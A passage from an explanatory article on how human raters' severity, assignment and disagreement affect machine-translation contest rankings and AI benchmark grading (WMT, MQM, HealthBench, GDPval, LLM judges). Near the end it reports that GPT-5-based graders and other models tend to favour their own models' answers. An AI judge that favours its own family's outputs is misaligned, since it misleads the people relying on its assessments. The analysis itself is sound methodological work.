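| Scores deleted | Rankings that changed, segments shown alone | Rankings that changed, segments in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

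She also kept all the ratings but divided the human translations' scores by various amounts to simulate worse translators. In the 2020 English–German contest, a system called AFRL originally ranked slightly above one called PROMT_NMT, but the difference was not significant. Although the ratings of both systems stayed the same, dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 put AFRL significantly ahead, and dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead.

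Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places, and the test can't determine which order is correct. Small changes still matter because researchers use WMT's scores to decide which automatic measures of translation quality to trust.

Knowles also found that some documents were hard for nearly every machine system, although the systems had not been rated on the same documents. She suggested rating all systems on the same documents and giving every rater the same calibration task, so that each rater's mean and standard deviation would be based on identical work. She warned that raters might still behave differently on the calibration task than on the rest of their work.

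### Counting errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark individual errors instead of choosing a number. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from European research projects of the 2010s. The translator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A fixed table then turns the errors into a score:

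| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark (a matter of taste) | 0 |

A segment with one major mistranslation, two minor style errors and a misplaced comma scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. Lower scores are better. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst score is 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart.

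Six professionals for each language pair used MQM to rate ten translations of each test set from WMT's 2020 English–German and Chinese–English contests. Three of the six rated each document, and the documents rotated through all 20 possible groups of three. Each rater assigned to a document rated all ten translations of it, so no system could gain from being assigned a more lenient rater.

The rankings changed substantially under MQM. One English–German human translation rose from last of the ten at WMT to third, behind the two other human translations. A Chinese–English human translation rose from ninth to second.

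Rater assignment was only one of the differences from WMT's method, so it can't take all the credit. The raters' expertise probably mattered more for the human translations. When Freitag and colleagues asked other professionals and crowd workers to score the same translations on a 7-point scale, the professionals again put every human translation ahead of every machine, while the crowd workers put that Chinese–English human translation seventh. (The professionals also supplied three ratings per segment to the crowd's one.)

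The z-scores had also changed the original result considerably. In Chinese–English, the raw averages of the eight machine systems lay within 1.5 points of one another on the 100-point scale. DeepMind's system ranked first by raw average and VolcTrans fifth, but z-scores put VolcTrans first and DeepMind sixth, as did MQM. Over all eight systems, the rank correlation with MQM is −0.60 for the raw averages and 0.36 for the z-scores. With so few systems, both correlations could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that z-scores made this ranking worse.

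### Simulating hundreds of contests

Raters who use MQM still differ in strictness. Riley and colleagues found that professionals' scores for the same translations were often distributed very differently, apparently because some raters marked errors as major (5 points) that others marked as minor (1 point).

Their study of rater assignment used translations of 181 documents from WMT's 2022 contests, by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three professionals rated every system's version of each document, from a pool of seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese. They produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings. The documents were divided into the buckets mentioned in the first section, each with its own three raters. The English–German groups overlapped in a ring. If the raters are called A to G, the first bucket went to A, B and C, the second to B, C and D, and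 so on round to the seventh, which went to G, A and B. Raters A and D never rated the same document, but B and C each shared documents with both. The six English–Chinese raters formed two separate groups of three, with one bucket each.

Because every translation had three ratings, the researchers could simulate smaller studies. Each simulated study used some of the documents and, in most cases, only one rating of each translation. The researchers varied which rater's score they kept to imitate good and bad ways of assigning translations to raters. They usually ran 250 simulations of each method. A good method should produce much the same ranking every time.

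### Stable ranking probability

They measured this with the stable ranking probability, or SRP. Take two studies that used the same method. The second supports the first if every difference that was statistically significant in the first has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. SRP is the share of pairs of studies in which this happens:

SR(e₁, e₂) = 1 if, for all systems i and j, "i is significantly better than j in e₁" implies "i is better than j in e₂", and 0 otherwise

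SRP = sum of SR(e₁, e₂) over all ordered pairs of studies / number of ordered pairs

The pairs are ordered because study 1 may support study 2 without study 2 supporting study 1. Here is an invented example with three studies of systems A, B and C.

| Study | Ranking, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A beats C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A beats C, B beats C |
| 3 | A, C, B | A beats B |

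Three studies make six ordered pairs. Study 3 does not support study 2, because it ranks C above B, and study 2 does not support study 3, because it ranks B above A. In the other four pairs, one study does support the other, so SRP is 4/6, or 67%.

SRP gives no partial credit. If 20 pairs of systems were close in quality, and a second study independently confirmed the direction of each difference 97% of the time, SRP would be 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of the systems were so far apart in quality that nearly any study would order them correctly, and ordinary rank correlations mostly reflect those pairs. The dozen or so measures they tried all led to the same recommendations.

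Under this measure, a study that finds no significant differences counts as supported by every other study, so even a tiny, uninformative study could look stable. This probably had little effect here, because almost every simulated study found significant differences between the systems that were far apart.

### One rater for all versions of a document

The researchers compared three ways of dividing the translations among raters. In same-rater grouping, which they call "pseudo-side-by-side", one rater receives every system's version of a document, but the versions don't appear on the screen together. In system-balanced grouping, each rater receives the same number of translations from every system, but the documents may differ between systems. The third method places no restrictions on which translations a rater receives.

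An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two equally good systems each make errors worth 10 points on a hard document and 2 points on an easy one. One rater is accurate, and the other is strict and doubles every score.

| What the strict rater receives | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions of the hard document | (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 | (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 |
| A's hard document and B's easy one | (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 | (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 |
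| Both of A's documents | (20 + 4) / 2 = 12 | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 |

Only same-rater grouping, in the first row, gives the correct tie. In the second row, each rater scores one translation from each system, but the strict rater doubles a large score for A and a small one for B. Over hundreds of documents, these chance imbalances partly cancel out, but they still add noise.

In the simulations, same-rater grouping greatly improved stability at every number of documents. For English–German, it roughly doubled SRP compared with unrestricted assignment. System-balanced grouping also helped a lot, but generally less. Because same-rater grouping is also simple to organise and needs no extra ratings, Riley and colleagues strongly recommend it.

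### When z-scores help

Riley and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the scores afterwards can make up for a poor assignment. They compared unadjusted scores with z-scores, mean normalisation and error normalisation. Mean normalisation multiplies each rater's scores by a factor that gives all raters the same average. Error normalisation then gives more weight to raters who marked more errors, on the theory that experts seldom mark false errors but often miss real ones.

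With same-rater grouping and equal workloads, z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the improvement was modest for English–Chinese and almost disappeared for English–German when studies had many documents. Without any grouping, z-scores helped much more, and for English–Chinese they could match the stability of same-rater grouping. Mean normalisation helped a little less, and error normalisation hardly helped.

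In the second and third rows of the example above, mean normalisation and z-scores would both restore the tie between the two systems. But in the third row they would produce a tie even if A were worse, because each rater saw only one system. Z-scores do better in the simulations because unrestricted assignment usually gives each rater a mixture of systems. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in studies that did not follow their other recommendations.

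Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) later found some support for the theory that raters miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, raters reviewed and edited existing error marks, which could be their own, another person's or a computer's. The marks improved, mostly because the second pass found errors that the first had missed. However, a reviewer who sees someone else's marks, like an examiner who sees the first marker's comments, is no longer an independent rater.

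### Equal and unequal workloads

If an evaluation lets people rate as much as they like, a few fast workers can end up doing most of it. To study this, the researchers measured how evenly the simulated studies spread the work, using normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p / log R

R is the number of raters in the pool, and p is one rater's share of the ratings. The result is 1 if six raters each do a sixth of the ratings, and log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, if two of the six each do half. The second split is about as uneven as an English–Chinese study could be, because each of the two buckets needed at least one rater.

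Equal workloads produced more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads did for English–Chinese. Using z-scores didn't reverse either finding.

Riley and colleagues use the agreement figures from the first section to explain the contrast. On single documents, the English–Chinese raters agreed less about the order of the systems than the English–German raters did (Kendall's tau of 0.29 against 0.40). Over all the documents that two raters shared, the English–Chinese raters agreed more (0.85 against 0.69). When one English–Chinese rater did a whole bucket, the disagreements on single documents averaged out, and the choice of rater made little difference. When three raters split the bucket, each contributed fewer documents, and the result depended more on who got which document. The English–German raters differed more in their overall rankings, so relying on a few of them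 was riskier.

This explanation is plausible, but the two overall figures come from pairs of raters who shared different numbers of documents. Two English–Chinese raters in the same bucket shared 90 or 91 documents, while two English–German raters shared about 26 or 52, if any. Averaging over more documents removes more noise, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.69 would probably have appeared even if both groups of raters were equally consistent.

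The simulation may also exaggerate the benefit of unequal workloads. If one person rates each English–Chinese bucket, there are only 3 × 3 = 9 possible choices of raters, so about one in nine pairs of simulated studies on the same documents would contain identical ratings. Real repetitions would never match exactly, because even the same rater would not repeat every mark.

Riley and colleagues still recommend giving raters equal workloads, and they recommend clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on individual documents. They also advise collecting only one rating per item so that the budget covers more documents, which a later section examines.

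### A stable ranking can be wrong

A rater who always ranked the systems alphabetically would achieve a stable ranking probability (SRP) of 100%. More realistically, if every rater in the pool prefers literal translations, every repetition of the evaluation will favor the systems that translate literally. When Edgeworth's guessers estimated the weight of a sovereign, averaging likewise could not remove an error that most of them shared.

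Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method could reduce the variation in a ranking while moving it away from the true order. Their simulations couldn't detect this, because every simulated study drew on the same six or seven raters. SRP therefore measures how well a ranking would hold up if the same raters were reassigned, not whether new raters would agree with it. The raters were experienced professionals, so the advice may not apply to crowd workers. The study also deals only with rankings, where a rater's severity can cancel out between systems. This doesn't help someone who wants to know how good a single system is.

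### What WMT does now

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and the cheaper Error Span Annotation (ESA) as WMT's de facto standards. In ESA, raters mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them further, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

The 2025 contest used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers divided the work into tasks of about an hour. One person did each task, which contained translations by several systems. The organisers collected two ratings for each segment under ESA and one under MQM. Every ESA rater also completed the same control task once, much as Knowles had proposed, so that researchers could estimate each person's severity and reliability. The official score, however, is a plain average of the segment scores, with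 no z-scores.

Plain averages compare systems fairly if every rater scores all the systems on the same documents, but a one-hour task leaves little time for that. English–Japanese raters took 89 seconds per segment, so they could rate about 40 segments in a task. The human evaluation covered 19 translations of each text, so a rater who scored all of them could rate only about two segments from each. An average English news article in the test had nearly seven segments, so rating all 19 versions would take about three hours. Forty people worked on that language pair, and different raters must have scored different versions unless the same person took on several related tasks.

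The organisers list only one rater each for English–Czech and Czech–German, so differences in severity between raters can't affect those rankings. Each ranking does, however, depend on one person's taste.

For the other ESA pairs, the correlation between raters on the control task ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. Average scores for the Arabic translations ran from 0.9 to 78.5, so raters could easily agree on which were good, whereas no Maasai translation averaged above 10. The higher correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Arabic raters were better.

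Raters of English–Serbian translations disagreed in a way that neither a plain average nor a z-score can handle. The task asked for Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet, but some systems used the Latin one. A researcher who checked the ratings found that raters had marked whole segments as wrong for this reason alone, but gave them scores from 10 to 90. Correcting for a rater's average severity would not help the systems that used the wrong alphabet, because the problem lowered only their scores.

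### Several translations on one screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), including some of the WMT organisers, tested a version of ESA that shows several translations of a document together. Professional translators rated ten English–Japanese translations, with one to four on the screen at a time. Each rater saw all the translations of a given document, as in same-rater grouping.

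| | One at a time | Two together | Three together | Four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Average gap between two raters' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap when one rater scored the same translation twice | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Similarity between rankings from part of the data and all of it | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |

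The researchers recommend showing raters three translations at a time. This cut rating time by 31% and increased agreement among raters. The evidence that it makes rankings more stable is weaker, because stability rose only slightly with three translations and fell with two or four. Individual raters were also no more consistent with themselves when they saw three.

All ten translations also received higher average scores when raters saw three at a time. The human translation gained 5.8 points and rose from fifth place to third. Karpinska and colleagues similarly found that human stories scored higher next to a machine's. Zouhar and colleagues found that having a stronger translation on the same screen had a very small but consistent effect on a translation's score, and they consider its practical importance negligible. The effect may be negligible for the ranking, but a system that scored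 76 in a contest with one translation per screen and 79 in the next year's contest, with three per screen, may not have improved.

WMT (2026) announced plans to use contrastive evaluation in the 2026 contest, and *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the organisers' results under the title "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". *In the Blind* (2026) analysed the published ratings and reports that they contain 102,060 rated items from 48 systems. Only 19.2% of segment-system pairs received more than one rating, so most translations' scores depend on a single rater.

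WMT introduced "dynamic" sampling so that people could rate nearly all the entries, rather than only those that automatic measures had preselected. If such a scheme gives more ratings to the leading systems as results come in, raters who start late will see better translations than those who start early. Suppose the early raters' scores average 70 and the late raters' average 85, both with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 85 would then become a z-score of +1 if an early rater gave it, and 0 if an equally strict late rater did.

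## How often graders disagree about chatbot and expert-level answers, 2020 to 2026

Translation raters can check each sentence against a source text, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such reference, so the developers who first trained chatbots on human preferences had to accept considerable disagreement. In a preference dataset, people see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. With two options, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic reported agreement of about 63% between its own researchers and its crowd workers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites agreement of more than 80% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions from 2023.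 The MT-Bench figure excludes comparisons that someone called a tie, which are often the closest ones.

### The physicians and professionals who grade

Later evaluations used experts. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests how well AI systems answer health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians grade answers against written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals.

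Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these grades, from 186 physicians. Each grade marks one criterion as "met" or "not met" for one answer. Most cases (94%) had two graders, and none had more than five. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The public data identify physicians only by number, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

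Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, for which several physicians write and adjudicate the criteria. Adjudication settles some disagreements about what a good answer needs before grading begins, so measuring agreement between graders would not reveal those disagreements.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system's work is as good as a professional's. The tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI required the professionals who wrote them to have at least four years of experience, and put applicants through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It recruited other experts in the same occupations to grade the results.

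Each grader saw a task and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every AI model produced three pieces of work for each of 220 tasks, and three different people graded each piece. Two graders of the same piece agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit given when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

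As in the paired audiology scores, comparing two pieces of work cancels out a grader's strictness but not a dislike of AI style. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

In a follow-up, other experts looked at work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. In 23% of their ratings, they said GPT-5's work was better.

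### Why the figures are not on one scale

GDPval's 70.8% and HealthBench's 77.5% of undivided cases look similar, but they measure different things. GDPval's measure is

agreement = average of 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

where a win for the AI scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Two people who chose among the three options at random would match exactly 33% of the time, but their agreement by this measure would be 56%.

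The share of wins matters too. In GDPval, the older model GPT-4o beat the human expert in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 did so in 39%. Leave ties aside, and suppose that two graders agree on 80% of the comparisons for each model. Cohen's kappa then converts the same 80% into very different results:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 12.5% | 39% |
| Agreement by chance | 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.78 | 0.39² + 0.61² = 0.52 |
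| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.09 | (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58 |

Graders in GDPval agreed most about the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak work is easier to tell from a human's. But some of the higher agreement would occur even if the graders were guessing, because they would nearly always guess that the human won.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of research papers. One set of their ratings had 84.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.12, while another had 87.6% and 0.47. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 83% in the first set and 77% in the second, so raters in the first set agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

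The same level of agreement can also look better or worse depending on which cases are counted. Kim and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the two agree on 75% of all papers, with a kappa of 0.33.

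Medical benchmarks often report macro-F1 instead. This takes the F1 score for "met" and the F1 score for "not met", treating one grader's labels as the correct ones, and averages the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that macro-F1 is less sensitive than raw agreement to lopsided labels. Guessing at the usual rates gives 0.5, which *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses as its lower bound. In fact, when two graders pass the same share of answers, macro-F1 is just kappa on another scale:

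macro-F1 = (1 + κ) / 2

Physicians' macro-F1 with one another in HealthBench ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. This converts to a kappa of roughly 0.14 to 0.46, so agreement is weaker than the macro-F1 scores suggest.

Several evaluations from 2026 used other scoring scales. In *MKA*, a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts independently marked each criterion pass or fail. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, experts coded conversations for conflict resolution and project management, and their agreement was still moderate after several rounds of calibration. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, three annotators gave partial credit to the same answers. In the audiology study from the first section, pairs of raters gave numerical scores.

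| Study | Scale | Experts per item | Reported agreement between experts | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench data in Borgohain and Mariathas | Met or not met | Usually 2 | 77.5% of cases undivided | Kappa about 0.38 (calculated here) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | AI better, tie or worse | 3 | 70.8%, with half credit for a tie against a win | Not reported |
| *MKA* | Pass or fail | 3 | 99.8% | Kappa 0.996 |
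| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Numerical score or "not applicable" | 1 or 2, where experts rated at all | – | Kappa 0.45 to 0.64 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Partial credit | 3 | 46.7% of pairs within ten percentage points | – |
| *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* | Composite score | 2 of 4 | – | Intraclass correlation 0.57 for one rater |

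For the HealthBench row, physicians passed 77% of answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. Two randomly chosen physicians disagree about 22% of the time and therefore agree about 78% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is (0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.38 when calculated from unrounded figures.

Even the chance-corrected column is not a ranking of graders, because they judged different things. The MKA experts checked fairly objective criteria, whereas GDPval graders judged whole pieces of work, including style and layout. Breaking a judgment into checkable parts can greatly raise agreement, but whoever chooses the parts must then make the difficult judgment. When the business annotators each wrote their own criteria for a question, their lists averaged 10.7 items, and two lists typically differed in length by 3.6 items.

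### Slips, missing information and close calls

Two graders may disagree because one was careless, but no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often this happened. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that similar inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement in HealthBench, but they are extrapolating from a different task.

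Missing information has better evidence behind it. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench prompts by kind of uncertainty.

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which graders split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often graders disagreed, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit what nobody knows. But when the user hasn't given enough information, one physician may want the AI to ask a question first and another may accept a cautious answer.

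Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better prompts would help only a little, because these categories explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement. That figure understates the effect. Measures of explained variation tend to be low for yes-or-no outcomes, since even a perfect estimate of a 28% risk can't predict which cases will split. If the prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording caused no more splits than the clear ones, the overall rate in this part of the data would fall from 19% to 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. (This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement and that repairing the prompts would remove it.)

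Physicians disagreed somewhat more when a criterion called for a value judgment, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in their rate of disagreement, and physicians who graded within their specialty agreed no more than others. The second result is weak because the researchers had only inferred each physician's specialty.

Graders also disagree because answers are close in quality. HealthBench physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the answer had a pass rate below one half, but on only 1.9% where almost everyone passed it. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because the pass rate is calculated from the same votes as the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the vote in question, a smaller effect remained. GDPval's graders also agreed less about stronger models. Its 70.8% agreement rate is for systems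 from 2025, and agreement could well be lower on later systems that come closer to human experts.

Finally, graders may value different things, as essay markers do. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy, so graders' priorities could determine which answer they preferred. These priorities can also differ between groups of people, as the next section shows for safety ratings.

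### When more than one rating is right

A grader may find two ratings equally defensible and have to pick one because the form allows only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" partly undefined. None of the explanations above account for it, because they all treat each grader as having one opinion.

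Take a comment that 20% of raters consider toxic, 50% consider harmless, and 30% could reasonably call either. If the last group chooses at random, the form records

share answering "toxic" = 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 35%

Another comment might also be labeled "toxic" by 35% of raters, but with every rater quite sure of their answer. The form would give the same result for both comments, however many raters filled it in. Yet 50% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label for the first comment, compared with 35% for the second. A website that removes comments when at least 40% of people would accept that label should remove the first and keep the second.

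Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover raters' underlying opinions in general only if the form has an option for every combination of defensible ratings. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can tick every rating they would accept, and the researchers call the ticked ratings a response set.

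They then tested whether this matters when a company chooses an AI judge, a language model that grades in place of people. The experiment used 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, and eight commercial language models as judges. The researchers asked each model for single ratings and for response sets, ten times per item. They ranked the judges on a range of measures of agreement with human ratings. Then they checked how well the top judge on each measure would decide which outputs to filter and estimate how common a property is.

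The judges handled ambiguous items very differently. When one model answered "not fluent" on the fluency task, it would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, while for another model the figure was 53%. Such differences can reverse a ranking. On the toxicity task, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

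The human response sets in this comparison are simulated, because the existing datasets contained only single ratings. Guerdan and colleagues varied the probability that a person who chose one label would also accept the other, using the range they had found among the AI judges. Within each task, they kept this probability the same for every item. The experiment therefore shows how badly the standard method could go wrong if people behave this way, but not how often it does. When the simulated people rarely accepted both labels, the best measures based on single ratings did nearly as well as the new one.

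In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items was enough to correct the rest fairly well. However, ticking every acceptable answer may take human raters more effort.

### Disagreement without severity

Graders can disagree a great deal and still be equally strict. In HealthBench, differences in graders' severity account for 2.4% of the variance in grades. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, and the remaining 81.8% is residual. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this residual as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it also includes real differences between answers, because their model has no term for the individual case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, that difference is counted in the residual.

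The disagreement rate can be used to estimate roughly how much of the variance in grades comes from severity, interaction and noise together. For yes-or-no grades, the chance that two physicians disagree is twice that variance, so a rate of 22% implies a variance of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18.

| Source | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Differences between cases that physicians agree on | 23% |
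| Physician severity | 2% |
| Interaction and noise | 58% |

Most of the variance still comes from disagreement about particular cases. If all graders were equally severe, the rate of disagreement would fall only from 22% to 21%.

Even so, 2.4% is enough to distort a badly designed comparison. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in physicians' pass rates, although some of that may come from differences in the cases they graded. In a nested design, where each system has its own graders, the gap between two equally good systems would have a standard deviation of about 9 points with one physician per system and still about 3 with ten.

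*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports even smaller differences in severity between raters. Three AI models wrote code for 207 statistical tasks in SAS, a statistics package, and nine experienced raters scored the results on ten criteria, each worth up to 5 points. The variance between raters was 0.0014, so their average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.04 points, while the residual variance was 2.80. Song and colleagues conclude that the raters were highly consistent.

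Raters can give the same average score and still disagree about individual answers. The published standard deviations suggest that such disagreement accounts for at most a quarter of the model's residual variance of 2.80, and possibly much less. The residual also includes differences between tasks, because the model has no term for the task. Scores would vary widely even if raters agreed, because many programs either ran perfectly or failed completely. The average of three raters' scores appears to have a variance of at least 2.33 across answers. Averaging over three raters removes two-thirds of the variance from their disagreement, so that variance can be at most (2.80 − 2.33) × 3/2, or about 0.7.

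The design also makes it impossible to detect whether one group of raters was stricter than another, because no rater scored criteria from two groups. Three raters scored the quality of the code, another three checked whether it ran, and the last three judged the output. The models averaged 94% for the code and 52% for the output, and a strict third group would widen that gap. Each group did score all three models, so the comparison between models was crossed. Quality controllers also reviewed the scores before the analysis and may have removed some of the differences between raters.

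### What two, three or four raters can show

With nine raters in three separate groups, only six independent comparisons of severity are possible. The true standard deviation could easily be twice the estimate, but that would still be less than a tenth of a point. The small estimate is good evidence that these nine people, who came from the same field and trained together, were similarly severe, but it is weak evidence that another nine would be.

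All four raters who scored the audiology consultations preferred the AI to human audiologists. The result held when the researchers left out each rater in turn, so no one person produced it. But if audiologists were evenly divided, four chosen at random would all agree one time in eight. The 115 pairs of consultations are therefore strong evidence of these four raters' opinions but much weaker evidence of the profession's.

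In the business benchmark, 46.7% of pairs of human scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 40% of pairs of a human and an automated score. The comparison focused on only ten assignments with three annotators each, which would make 30 human pairs. Since 46.7% of 30 is 14 and 40% is 12, two pairs could account for the whole difference.

When two graders split 1–1 on a case, there is no majority, and the overall rate of splits isn't enough to determine how physicians in general would vote. The table below shows two hypothetical populations of physicians that would both produce the 22% disagreement seen in HealthBench.

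| | 44% of cases divide physicians evenly, and they are unanimous on the rest | On every case, 87% of physicians hold one view and 13% the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians agree | 78% | 78% |
| Four physicians split 2–2 | 17% | 7% |
| The majority view matches one random physician | 78% | 87% |

The first population has no accepted answer for many cases, while the second has one for every case and may disagree only because graders make mistakes. An evaluator would want to discuss the cases with the first group and collect more votes from the second. Grading a few hundred cases four times each would help distinguish the two populations.

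### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Developers often judge an automated grader by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. When the two figures match, it can seem that no grader could do better. Borgohain and Mariathas take this view of GPT-4.1, which had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against HealthBench physicians. They describe the physicians' disagreement as a cap on the achievable score.

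For raw agreement, human agreement is the lowest value that the ceiling on a judge's score can have. The last row of the table shows that a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with a randomly chosen physician 78% of the time in the first population and 87% in the second, although human agreement is the same in both. The best possible judge agrees with individual people at least as often as they agree with each other, because the majority view is on average at least as close to each vote as another person's vote is. Against the majority of a large panel instead of one person, a judge could score close to 100%.

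Some automated judges exceed human agreement. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors graded the same student assignments with a kappa of 0.77, while the automated grader's kappa was 0.87 with one instructor and 0.84 with the other. The 130 scores came from only five students and one run of the system, and the study does not claim that the system grades better than the instructors. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another medical evaluation in which a panel of language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They attribute the higher figure to the models' greater consistency.

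Other automated judges agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other. GDPval's grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, against 70.8% between experts, and the corresponding figures for MKA were 96.2% and 99.8%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that a different judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 71.9%. This result doesn't establish parity with the 70.8% between experts, because the study merged ties with wins and, with only 32 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%.

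The standard for accepting an automated grader can also be lenient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three chief physicians grade 159 answers, and scored each physician against a reference based on the other two. An automated grader passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. With three physicians, the lower quartile lies between the lowest score and the middle one. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval is wider.

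An automated judge that agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other can still pick the wrong system if its errors consistently favour one style of answer, because those errors don't cancel out as random ones do. GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Developers who use a judge to compare systems should therefore check its agreement with experts separately for each system, and which system gains when the two disagree.

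## Who is in the rater pool: disagreement as error or as information

Checking an automated judge against human graders requires choosing which graders it should match. The choice hardly matters when they are checking whether a translation leaves out a number, because careful graders will all find the omission, but it matters much more when they are judging whether a chatbot's joke is offensive. Some researchers treat disagreement about that kind of question as error, and others treat it as information.

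On one view, disagreement is error. Each item has a correct label, and raters miss it because they are careless, poorly trained or prejudiced. The evaluator recovers the label by training the raters, having them settle their differences or averaging their answers. The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each item's true label, belongs to this tradition.

On the other view, the spread of answers to a subjective question is part of what the evaluator should measure. If 60% of people find a joke harmless and 40% find it offensive, the single label "harmless" hides the minority's objection. Pandita and colleagues note that dataset builders commonly collect three to five ratings per item and merge them before publication, so nobody else can see the disagreement.

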